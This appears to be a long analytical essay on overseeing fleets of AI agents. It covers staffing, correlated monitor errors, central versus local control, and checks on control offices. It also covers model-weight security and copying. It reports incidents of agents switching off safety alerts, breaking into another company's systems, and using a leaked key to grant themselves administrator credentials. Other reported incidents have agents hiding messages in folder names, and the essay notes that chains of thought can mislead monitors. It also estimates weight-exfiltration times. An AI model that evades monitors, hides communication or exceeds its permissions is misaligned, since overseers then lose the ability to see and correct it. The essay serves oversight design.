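Having two reviewers work each day takes three employees, but filling one post around the clock takes 4.2. Once the review workload is this small, better AI review hardly reduces the staff, because round-the-clock coverage sets the minimum. If the company wants one person each from safety, security and research on duty at all hours, it still needs about 13 people.

The investigator's mistakes add to the monitor's, raising the number of harmful actions that no person sees in this example from about six a week to eleven or twelve. Checking a random 5% of the dismissed flags, about 41 a day, would almost double the reviewers' work and find a wrongly dismissed real case only about once a month. Planted cases give faster results. OpenAI's methods include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat the monitors.

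### Errors that reviewers share

Using two monitors, with a flag from either one enough for a review, helps most when they miss different harmful actions. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% escapes both. In the example, that would reduce missed harmful actions from six a week to one every twelve days. But if both monitors run on the same weights, they are likely to misjudge many of the same actions. Close to 10% could then still escape, and the company would gain little from paying for the second monitor.

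The same concern applies when the monitor and the agents run on closely related models. A model that doesn't recognize an action as harmful may take it as an agent and approve it as a reviewer. A company can reduce this risk by using models with different training and adding checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a fixed limit on how many records an agent may delete. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and tired reviewers probably make some of the same ones as each other, but their mistakes are less likely to match the model's.

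Reviewers can also rely on the same bad evidence. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that these notes don't always reflect a model's real motives or goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in them. If the notes are misleading, a second reviewer who reads them, whether a model or a person, may be misled in the same way.

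The problem may be growing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that the chain of thought of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If the trend continues, OpenAI expects soon to have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems. This makes OpenAI's fourth layer more valuable, because a network log records which computers an agent contacted, regardless of what the agent wrote about its plans.

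Agents can interfere with the monitors as well. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts from a monitoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). An AI reviewer saves no labour if its alerts never arrive, so somebody has to check regularly that they still work, ideally by triggering one on purpose. No agent under review should have permission to change the alerts.

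### Who answers for the decision

If an AI investigator wrongly dismisses a flag, the company can't discipline it, and a court can't question it about its duties. The responsible person must therefore be whoever approved its use, set its sensitivity and decided which flags it could dismiss on its own. Unless the company names that person in advance, the engineers who built the tool and the reviewers who relied on it can blame each other.

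The law may also require human overseers. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the EU's AI Act calls for humans to oversee high-risk systems effectively. An employee who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour would hardly meet that standard. The employee needs enough time to disagree, access to the underlying records and the authority to stop the system.

A company can still let a monitor make some decisions alone. A mistaken pause in research does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to let a monitor impose one when no person is available. Notifying another company that an agent may have broken into its systems has legal consequences, so a person should make that decision. A person should also decide when to restart the work, because the monitor that missed a danger the first time may well miss it again.

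## Which tasks belong at the centre, and which closer to the instance?

Whoever decides whether to restart a paused job needs to know whether agents on other jobs have the same fault, which requires records from the whole deployment. That person also needs to know what the paused agents were supposed to be doing, which the team that set the task usually knows best. Much of the argument about central and local control arises because these two kinds of information are held in different places. The rest concerns cost, speed and the abuse of power.

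### Patterns across many instances

Suppose a hundred banks use agents on the same hosted model to assess loan applications, and each bank handles 200 applications a day. A flaw in the model makes it misread the income of self-employed people in one application out of 10,000. Each bank would see the error about once every 50 days and would probably treat each case as a one-off. Across all hundred banks, the error would occur about twice a day.

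The developer can't find the fault by reading the requests alone, because a refused loan looks much the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. Somebody who knows the bank's lending rules has to recognise the mistake. If only one bank in five notices its cases and reports them, the developer still hears of about three a week, which is enough to start looking for a common cause. So the banks should judge the cases and the developer should compare their reports, but this works only if the banks can report cases and somebody at the developer reads the reports.

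A central check can also catch mistakes before they spread from one agent to the next. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model in which each agent does part of a job, all are equally likely to make an error, and the job fails if any error survives to the end. A hub that sees all the agents' work catches each error with a fixed probability. With 100 agents that each have a 1% chance of error, the job fails 63% of the time without a hub (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A hub that catches 90% of errors cuts this to 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

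The model assumes the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when the agents, and perhaps the hub, run on the same weights.

### Costs that teams can share

Some oversight costs the same however many agents it covers. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) analyses groups that share such a fixed cost. Each member's share falls as the group grows, but each new member reduces it by less than the last.

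Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people. If the 300 jobs in the running example belong to 30 teams, and each team keeps its own post, the company needs 126 people. If all the teams share one post, it needs 4.2. But most of the saving comes from the first few teams to share. When two teams share a post, each saves 2.1 people, while the thirtieth team to join saves each of the others about 0.005 of a person. Three offices serving ten teams each would need 12.6 people, a tenth as many as with separate posts. The company can therefore get most of the saving without putting everything in one office.

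Setting common standards is another task that a company can do once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how business units tend to automate their work independently, then find it useful for their agents to communicate directly. If 30 teams have invented 30 log formats by then, investigators may have to reconcile any of 435 pairs of formats (30 × 29 ÷ 2). With a common format, each team adapts its software once. A company can impose one because it decides how its agents are set up, which nobody can do for agents with unrelated owners.

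### Hayek's argument for local decisions

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority should plan a whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He thought the answer depended on which arrangement made fuller use of what people know. A group of experts may be able to gather scientific knowledge in one place, but much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty.

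A central planner has to work from statistics, and statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A particular decision may depend on those details. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's point about statistics doesn't apply well to agents. Unlike his planner, a control office can have the complete logs as well as the totals, and at the prices assumed earlier a capable monitor can read them all for $432,000 a day. But the logs contain only what somebody has written down or an agent has read. A loan officer may know that a client's income drops every winter and recovers in spring. The billing team may know that a database labelled "test" has held live invoices since the last move to new machines. A central monitor has no access to either fact unless somebody has recorded it.

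Hayek also argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. This suggests sorting agents' rules by how often they need to change. A ban on reading the weights file can stay the same for years, so a central office can write it. The list of network devices that an agent may query can change every week, and in the Microsoft access-control system, the teams that owned the tools changed rules much faster than the central team had.

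He acknowledged that local people need some information about the rest of the economy, and thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its users only need to know that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

A company could give its teams a similar signal by publishing a risk rating for each model version. If agents running the version released on 3 September had deleted live records in two other departments, the rating would rise, and the billing team could lower its own limit on deletions without studying either case. But a few people at the centre would have to set the rating and could get it wrong, whereas a price comes from many buyers and sellers.

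### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956) treated control as a mathematical problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Psych Safety's guide to the book, which has the same title, explains that under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the situation has possible states.

Suppose 12 different faults can occur, the controller has three responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each fault. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for only one fault, so the three together can produce it for at most three of the 12. However well the controller chooses, the 12 faults will lead to at least four different outcomes (12 ÷ 3). The controller needs 12 responses to get the desired outcome every time.

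The law helps explain why a company can centralise stopping more easily than repair. When an inference engine refuses a job's requests, the agents get no more output, whatever they were doing wrong, so stopping needs only one response. Repair takes different steps for different faults, such as restoring deleted invoices, recovering a mistaken refund or reconnecting a router. A central office that did all the repairs would need procedures for every system in the company, while the teams that run those systems already have most of those procedures.

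Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, warns that applying the law to human institutions is "more art than science". Nobody can list all the faults that 30,000 agents might have. A central office can also widen its range of responses by using AI investigators, which can propose a different remedy for each case. The law therefore doesn't prove that control must be local. Managers can still use it to check their plans. If a control office expects dozens of kinds of trouble but can only stop jobs, its staff will either stop too many jobs or let too many problems continue.

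### Speed and breakdowns

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time. It concludes that safeguards need to be in place beforehand.

Suppose the billing agent starts a script that deletes 1,000 invoices a second. If a central stop order took effect after 35 seconds, the script would already have deleted 35,000 invoices, and it might keep running because it doesn't need the model. If the database allowed only 100 deletions without approval, the script could delete no more than 100 invoices without approval, because every deletion has to go through the database, whichever program sends the command. A central office could still choose the limit, as long as the database enforces it.

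Local control is also supposed to avoid a single point of failure. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a review of medical agents, lists that risk and delay among the drawbacks of a central controller, but it also describes consistency and clear points for human intervention as benefits.

Dividing a service into parts can make large outages rarer, but it doesn't by itself reduce the total time lost. If 30 separate fail-closed permission services each covered 1,000 agents and worked 99.9% of the time, the 30,000 agents would lose as many hours a year in total as with one service of the same reliability. But the outages would usually come at different times, so the company would seldom lose more than a thirtieth of its agents at once. That benefit disappears if all 30 services install the same faulty update. And 30 small teams may find it harder to reach 99.9% than one large team.

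### Experiments on where to put control

In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, a 2025 conference paper, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee compared central, distributed and hybrid checks on the same task. They believe theirs was the first direct comparison.

The system used three agents to answer questions. One classified the question, another looked up information and drafted an answer, and the last shortened the draft. The central version ran one check, on the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output as soon as it finished and tried again if the output failed. The hybrid version skipped some checks when the system had high confidence in the information it had found.

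All three versions answered the same 50 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. A language model then scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of answers | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in the information found | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
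| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

The distributed version took more than four times as long as the others. It also scored higher on transparency, meaning how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and their use of tools, although Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee had rated central and hybrid control higher on that point when describing the designs. With only 50 questions, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance, and the study reports only averages.

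The study is weak evidence about safety, because the agents only answered reading questions and nobody tried to attack the system. The agents had no chance to take a harmful action such as deleting a database. The central design checked the work once at the end, while the distributed design checked it after every step. A central monitor that read every step would presumably have been slow too, so the extra time may come from how often the system checked rather than where. The same software provided both the checks and the final scores, which could favour a system that retries until it passes.

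In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They compared a single agent with several kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The table gives the change in average success relative to a single agent on four of their six sets of tasks.

| Task | Team with a central coordinator | Team whose members discuss the task | Agents working separately |
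|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Planning in a Minecraft game | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70% |

The coordinator did best on financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at the same time. In the game, the same approach created useless work. To make one object, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only step that mattered. Agents working separately came last on all four tasks, but on a set of command-line tasks they gained 2% while the team with a coordinator lost 19%.

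Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The experiment measured how well the agents worked and did not test oversight. A coordinator takes part in the job, and its messages use computing that the agents could have spent on the task. A monitor that reads the logs doesn't interrupt the work this way. A company can therefore keep central records and a central way to stop its agents while letting them organise their work however suits the task.

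The results may also be out of date. The strongest models in the experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, and today's models would exceed that rate on many more tasks.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of central and decentralised coordination by giving each piece of work a set chance of going to a decentralised group. Changing the mixture had limited effects. The type of task and the experience agents retained from earlier work were associated with larger differences between the central and decentralised groups. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that no arrangement is best for every task.

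Neither experiment tested where a company should put its monitors. *AgentSoV* (2026) notes that no dedicated benchmark yet covers where to place them on a limited budget. It also cites research in which where and how observations were collected could matter more than the strength of the model that read them. Deciding how to collect observations may therefore deserve as much care as choosing the model.

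### Rules for agents with different owners

Central control becomes harder when agents from many companies do business with one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, which together can do what none of them can do alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss the most important ability, because only the network has it.

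They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with limited connections to the outside world. The market has four layers of protection: its rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The design combines central and local control. A central directory links every agent to its legal owner, while each agent runs in its own closed environment and must pass local safety checks before it can deal with others. Several independent bodies can investigate and intervene.

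The market would also have circuit breakers, which slow or halt activity when a measure such as the number of transactions rises too fast. A breaker could limit a few agents, a section of the market or all non-essential activity.

The running example shows why breakers are needed at more than one level. A job with 100 agents normally takes about 3.3 actions a second. If it doubles its rate, the total for all 30,000 agents rises by only 0.3%, which is too little to trip a central breaker. If all 300 jobs speed up by 20%, the total rises by 200 actions a second, but local breakers set to trip when a job doubles its rate would not trip.

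Some controls work through prices, much as Hayek described. An agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text duplicated what was already there, because the clutter makes searching harder for everyone. The fee would give the agent a reason to add less, even if it knew nothing about the other users. Tomašev and colleagues admit that duplicates are sometimes useful, so the fee formula would have to suit the database.

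They also expect capable agents to keep their activity just below any known threshold, and therefore want some thresholds to change and stay secret. That favours keeping those thresholds at the centre, because thirty teams are more likely to leak them than one office.

The proposal is untested, and many of its parts don't exist yet. Its layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that the central parts create a danger, because powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture the system and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon.

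### The danger of a powerful centre

A similar danger exists inside one company. Whoever runs the control office for 30,000 agents can read their records, widen their permissions and halt other people's projects.

Pope's *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that AI tends to concentrate power because it is easier to control than people are. A developer decides what a model learns from, which answers training rewards and what the model reads before it acts. It can also alter the model's internal processing directly. The model has no legal right to resist, and researchers can restore it to an earlier state and try again. Spending $50 million on a method for controlling one human would be a poor investment, but a method for controlling one model works on every copy. Since the most capable models are expensive to train, this power goes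 mainly to rich organisations.

Pope worries about societies in which governments and companies can turn money directly into loyal intelligence. An authoritarian government, for example, could have AI read most of its citizens' messages. Running a model costs far less than training it, though, so many people can share its skills. Regulation can spread power or concentrate it. Pausing all the leading developers would let others catch up, but pausing only half of them would help the rest pull ahead.

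*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops the political side of the argument. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials and obeyed a small group, the group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Pope's confidence that developers can control their models looks less justified after July and September 2026, when OpenAI's agents got round their limits. But the worry about power applies even if control is imperfect, since a dishonest official could do great harm with agents that obeyed 99% of the time.

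Automated review makes this worse. In the earlier example, it reduced the human reviewers on duty from 36 to two, so somebody who wanted to misuse the agents would have far fewer people to deceive or silence. Anyone who can retrain the monitor or rewrite its instructions may also be able to make it ignore a particular job. A human reviewer can object or go to a regulator, which is a reason to keep some people in the process even if a model is more accurate.

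Customers who distrust a central body can sometimes leave it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined whether this threat is enough to keep the body honest. In their model, a centre makes decisions for its group and can enrich itself at a member's expense. If the member leaves, everyone who remains pays a larger share of the fixed cost. When the cost is κ and the group has m members, one departure raises the centre's own share by:

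κ ÷ (m − 1) − κ ÷ m = κ ÷ (m × (m − 1))

If κ is 1, this comes to 0.5 in a group of two, 0.024 in a group of seven and 0.001 in a group of 30. The larger the group, the less the centre loses by cheating a member. With the values that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose, the threat of leaving deters cheating only in groups of up to seven, and groups of fewer than three save too little to be worth joining. Thirty agents would therefore need at least five centres.

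Thirty agents then played this as a game, using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Five runs began with one agent in charge of everyone, and five began with no groups. After the first period, the centres exploited members in 52.9% of cases in the runs that began with one agent in charge and 42.2% in the runs that began with no groups. In every run, several groups formed at some point, but they kept growing, breaking up and forming again.

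The larger model, GPT-6 Sol, faced the same decisions and chose to exploit more members 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna. When only Sol did so, its explanations more often mentioned that new members would replace those who left. Five runs of each kind are too few to settle which start is better, and the game openly offered exploitation as an option. Even so, the threat of losing a member deters a centre only if the loss lasts.

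On this model, customers who leave would put little pressure on a large AI developer, because losing one among two million makes almost no difference to its costs. Teams inside a company usually can't leave its control office. The company therefore needs other checks on the people who run that office.

### Checks on the centre, and the delay they cause

The simplest check is to require two people to approve any dangerous change. If one administrator in a hundred would abuse the power, and the company pairs administrators at random, only about one pair in 10,000 would consist of two such people. The protection is much weaker if both administrators report to a manager who wants the rule broken.

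The company also needs logs that its administrators can't alter and that record their own actions, such as exempting a job from monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a chained ledger like the one Oswal and Cadeddu built. Somebody outside the control office should hold the ledger's signing key.

A further safeguard is to divide authority, so that one group sets permissions, another keeps the logs, and a third can stop jobs. A person who wanted to misuse the agents in secret would then need help from at least two groups. But the groups need to differ in more than name. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that formally separate centres may behave alike if they run on the same model, and three offices that rely on one monitor would all miss what it misses.

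The main objection to these checks is that they slow down a stop. Suppose two people are on call, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes. The order to stop will be late 19% of the time if both must approve it, but only 1% of the time if either can give it alone. In five minutes, a job with 100 agents receives 1,000 more outputs, and the whole deployment takes 300,000 actions.

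To avoid most of this conflict, the company should let one person stop a job but require two people to restart it, widen its permissions, switch off a monitor or move the weights. Stopping needs to be quicker because a delay can let damage spread, whereas waiting for a permission usually just holds up some work.

Someone who can stop a job alone could also abuse that power, for example to halt a rival's project or put pressure on a customer. A second person should therefore review each stop within about an hour, and the job should stay paused until then. If the decision is whether to withdraw a hosted model from every customer, some of them may depend on it for urgent work, and a mistake could do enough harm to justify waiting a few minutes for a second approval first.

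### Where each task belongs

In the table, "centre" means the developer's or company's control office and the systems it runs. "Edge" means the team, customer or computer system closest to the agent's work.

| Task | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the log format and issuing instance identifiers | Centre | Investigators need to match records from different teams |
| Keeping logs | Both | The centre can compare jobs, and separate records help to expose a false one |
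| Running a first check on every output | Centre | The engine that runs the model already computes the numbers that a probe uses |
| Comparing cases from many jobs or customers | Centre | A fault that is rare at one bank may be frequent across a hundred |
| Issuing and revoking credentials | Centre | Staff can cut off an agent everywhere from one place |
| Writing the rules for a tool or database | Both | Its owners know which actions are dangerous, and central limits protect everyone else |
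| Enforcing those rules | Edge | The system that receives a command can refuse it before any damage occurs |
| Controlling access to the weights | Centre | The company needs a full list of copies, and two people should approve any transfer |
| Stopping a job | Centre | Refusing output works for every kind of fault, and one person can order it |
| Finishing or undoing a half-completed step | Edge | The safe way to do it depends on the system |
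| Covering nights and weekends | Centre | Many teams can share the cost of one post |
| Judging whether an action was right | Edge | The answer may depend on facts that nobody has written down |
| Repairing damage | Edge | Each system needs its own procedure |
| Approving a restart | Both | The team knows the task, and the centre knows about related incidents |
| Checking the control office | Edge | Its staff could alter any evidence that they alone held |

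## How does it change the answer that AI models can be copied?

A control office can keep a full list of its copies of the weights only if nobody makes one in secret. Governments can track uranium, oil and chips more easily, because whatever a thief takes is missing from the owner's store.

### Accounting for plutonium and for weights

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check civilian nuclear plants with a method called material accounting. The IAEA (2022) defines its terms in the *Safeguards Glossary*, and the central sum is short:

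opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount somebody might need to build a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

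The sum works because plutonium can't be in two places at once. Inspectors can weigh what remains in the store, and they have time to do so because making more takes months in a reactor, followed by extraction in a chemical plant. It also works for oil in a tank or chips in a warehouse.

Accounting for nuclear material is never exact. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Civilian plants in Britain and Japan have had accounting losses of enough material for scores of bombs, though this doesn't mean that anybody stole it. So inspectors also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether someone has opened a container.

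Applied to model weights, the sum can reveal a missing file, but it can't detect the developer's main problem, which is an extra copy on somebody else's machine. If a developer has 40 copies of a model at the start of the month, makes six more and deletes four, it should have 42. A search that finds 42 leaves nothing unaccounted for, but it would also find 42 if a thief had copied one of the files.

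Copying is also fast. Suppose the 30,000 agents in the running example use a model with 1.05 trillion weights, close to the size Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At one byte per weight, the file is 1.05 TB, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in 14 minutes. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can first round each weight to half a byte, which cuts the transfer to seven minutes.

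Someone who steals a model file can make a thousand copies of it, while someone who steals a thousand AI chips has only those chips. At eight chips to a server and about 130 kg per server, a thousand chips come to 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes. The thieves need lorries, people to disconnect the machines, and a building with enough electricity to run them, and the owner notices the theft at once.

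Because a model can be copied, its developer has to track the movement of copies instead of counting them. The developer can encrypt every copy and keep the keys in a service that logs each time it releases a key. If 100 servers run the model, each needs the key when it starts, so a request from a 101st machine stands out. Network equipment can also record how much data leaves the building. These records may reveal that a copy has got out, but they can't show how many further copies exist.

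### How OpenAI looked for its own checkpoints

In July 2026, OpenAI had to find every copy of a family of internal research models so that it could shut them all down. The models had driven most of an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's incident report, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the model family had been shut down and its weights locked down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference on the model mainly responsible and on models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the family, which it had found after the lockdown.

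Conditions for this search were unusually good. OpenAI owned or rented the machines, its executives were following the response, and nobody is known to have been hiding anything. OpenAI still missed a checkpoint for six days. It hasn't explained why, but it describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", and a search that starts from the busiest jobs would find such a model last.

A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days produces 1,440 files, or about 1,500 TB for the model in the example. Keeping them all costs about $38,000 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. That is very little compared with the cost of training, so researchers have little reason to delete any.

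A developer also can't find every relevant file by comparing hashes, because a little further training changes the hash completely, even though the model may behave almost as before. The inventory therefore has to record which checkpoint each model came from. OpenAI needed that information to stop the derived models.

OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed available copies from their original research locations. In August it reported that it had begun rekeying the checkpoints, but did not report finishing. Rekeying presumably means encrypting the files with new keys, so that anyone who kept an old key can no longer open them. It doesn't help if somebody has already made an unencrypted copy.

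On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material for a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Keys are as easy to copy as weights, so closing an intruder's accounts achieves little while the old key still works.

### Protecting the file

If nobody can recall a stolen copy, a developer has to put most of its effort into preventing the theft. The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five levels, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. The study lists 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's security company.

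*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that a company at level 1 of the scale can withstand amateurs, and one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates or its own disloyal employees. Level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, although developers will probably confine the weights to data centres. An ordinary laptop disk can hold a terabyte, so a thief could steal the weights from one such laptop without breaking into the data centre.

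Level 5 remains an ambition. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a first draft of what it would require, with the aim that developers could reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design has several layers:

- The whole research network has no connection to the outside world.
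- Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the programs that must read them, such as the inference engine. Only tested and signed code runs there.
- Other research systems stay outside the enclaves. Agents that run experiments work there too, in confined environments.
- A hardware device limits how much data can leave an enclave each second.

The limit on outgoing data is the most useful layer for an overseer, because it holds even if an attacker has defeated the other controls without anybody noticing. It works because a model is far larger than the answers it produces. In the running example, if each of the 1,000 actions a second produces 500 tokens, or about 2 kB of text, the limit must allow 2 MB a second out of the enclave.

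| Limit on data leaving the enclave | Shortest time to copy 1.05 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (an ordinary fast connection) | 14 minutes |
| 16 megabits a second (everything the agents write) | 6 days |
| 3.2 megabits a second (a fifth of what they write) | 30 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would stop the agents' work and presumably alert somebody. A thief who used a tenth of the 16 megabits per second would need about two months. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve all these times.

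Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's chain of thought before its answers leave the enclave, which would allow a lower limit on outgoing data. Monitors that depend on the chain of thought would then have to run inside the enclave too, putting more code next to the weights.

This protection works less well for a model that serves the public. OpenAI's API once processed 15 billion tokens a minute. If a tenth of those were output, the service would have taken about three hours to send out as much data as the example model contains. The draft covers only research and internal use, so it doesn't face this problem, and a network without outside connections couldn't serve customers anyway. A developer that wants both level 5 and a billion users will need to serve them with a different model or keep some copies of its best one under weaker protection.

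The design also makes research much harder. It bars enclaves at different sites from connecting directly, so transfers above the limit must go by encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Some of the hardware needed to protect model weights from being copied doesn't exist yet. Weights must be unencrypted inside a chip while it computes, so the chip has to resist physical tampering and keep its memory closed to the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this, and commercial designs don't try to defend against physical attack. Chipmakers need years to add such features.

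The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Nevo proposes a national programme for the United States in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of disloyal employee. Many of the same defences apply, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for such a model.

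### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining the file. In distillation, it sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that American officials accuse Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of doing this with Claude and ChatGPT. It adds that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

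A limit on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the same answers that customers pay to receive. The developer has to detect it from patterns of use, such as thousands of accounts sending similar requests, which is another task that depends on central records.

The methods that improve AI systems can also be stolen, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Unlike weights, these methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A developer could therefore lose its lead even if it protected every checkpoint perfectly. But someone who learns the methods, or collects a model's answers, still has to train a model, which takes time and chips, while someone who steals the weights does not.

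### Uniform copies help the overseer and spread faults

Copying also makes oversight cheaper per agent, as long as the copies stay on the developer's machines. If a thorough safety test of a model costs $3 million, that is $100 per agent for 30,000 agents and $3 per agent for a million. By contrast, testing 30,000 people would cost roughly 30,000 times as much as testing one.

A correction is just as easy to distribute. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes needs every owner to bring in their car, whereas a developer only has to load new weights onto its servers. If it updated ten of the 100 servers at a time, and each took 14 minutes to fetch the file, all 30,000 agents would have the corrected model in less than two and a half hours, and most could keep working throughout. The developer can also withdraw a faulty version from all the agents at the engine.

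However, one test doesn't cover all the conditions in which a model runs. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task. With ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The weights were the same, so testing the model under one set of conditions revealed little about how it would behave under another. A developer has to test each common combination of model, harness and tools, but that still takes far fewer tests than testing every agent.

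The July attack also shows how copies share faults. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded the model for probing off-limits parts of its environment, and that the model did this more often as training went on. Every agent that ran on the resulting weights started with the same tendency. OpenAI closed the route that agents had used for their message board, but this did not remove the tendency, which was in the weights. Within a day or so of the tests' restart, the agents had built a new route by hiding messages in folder names.

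Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so they can all fail at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain message can turn an agent against its owner. If 30,000 agents had independent weaknesses, about 300 would be vulnerable, and the company could probably cope. If they all run on one model, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 30,000 are. The average is 300 in both cases, but the worst plausible outcome is about a hundred times larger when the agents share a model.

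A company could divide the agents equally among three models. The chance that at least one model has the flaw would rise to about 3%, but each flawed model would affect only 10,000 agents. The company would have to test and maintain three models instead of one. Dividing the agents helps less if the models learned from similar data or from one another's answers, because they may then share the same flaw.

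Security engineers benefit more from using different products when they place them one behind the other. Thiergart and colleagues require each connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. An attacker who exploits a fault in one supplier's device must still defeat the other.

### Open-weight models and stolen copies

Almost all of these advantages disappear once the weights leave the developer's control. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, hosting a model lets its developer detect misuse, improve safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these powers. It can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to use the flaw will keep the old one.

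Safeguards inside the weights are also easy to overcome. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with a little further training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

Open weights also have benefits, some of which come from the same loss of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone else. Researchers can study the weights directly. And no developer or government can suddenly take the model away, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June.

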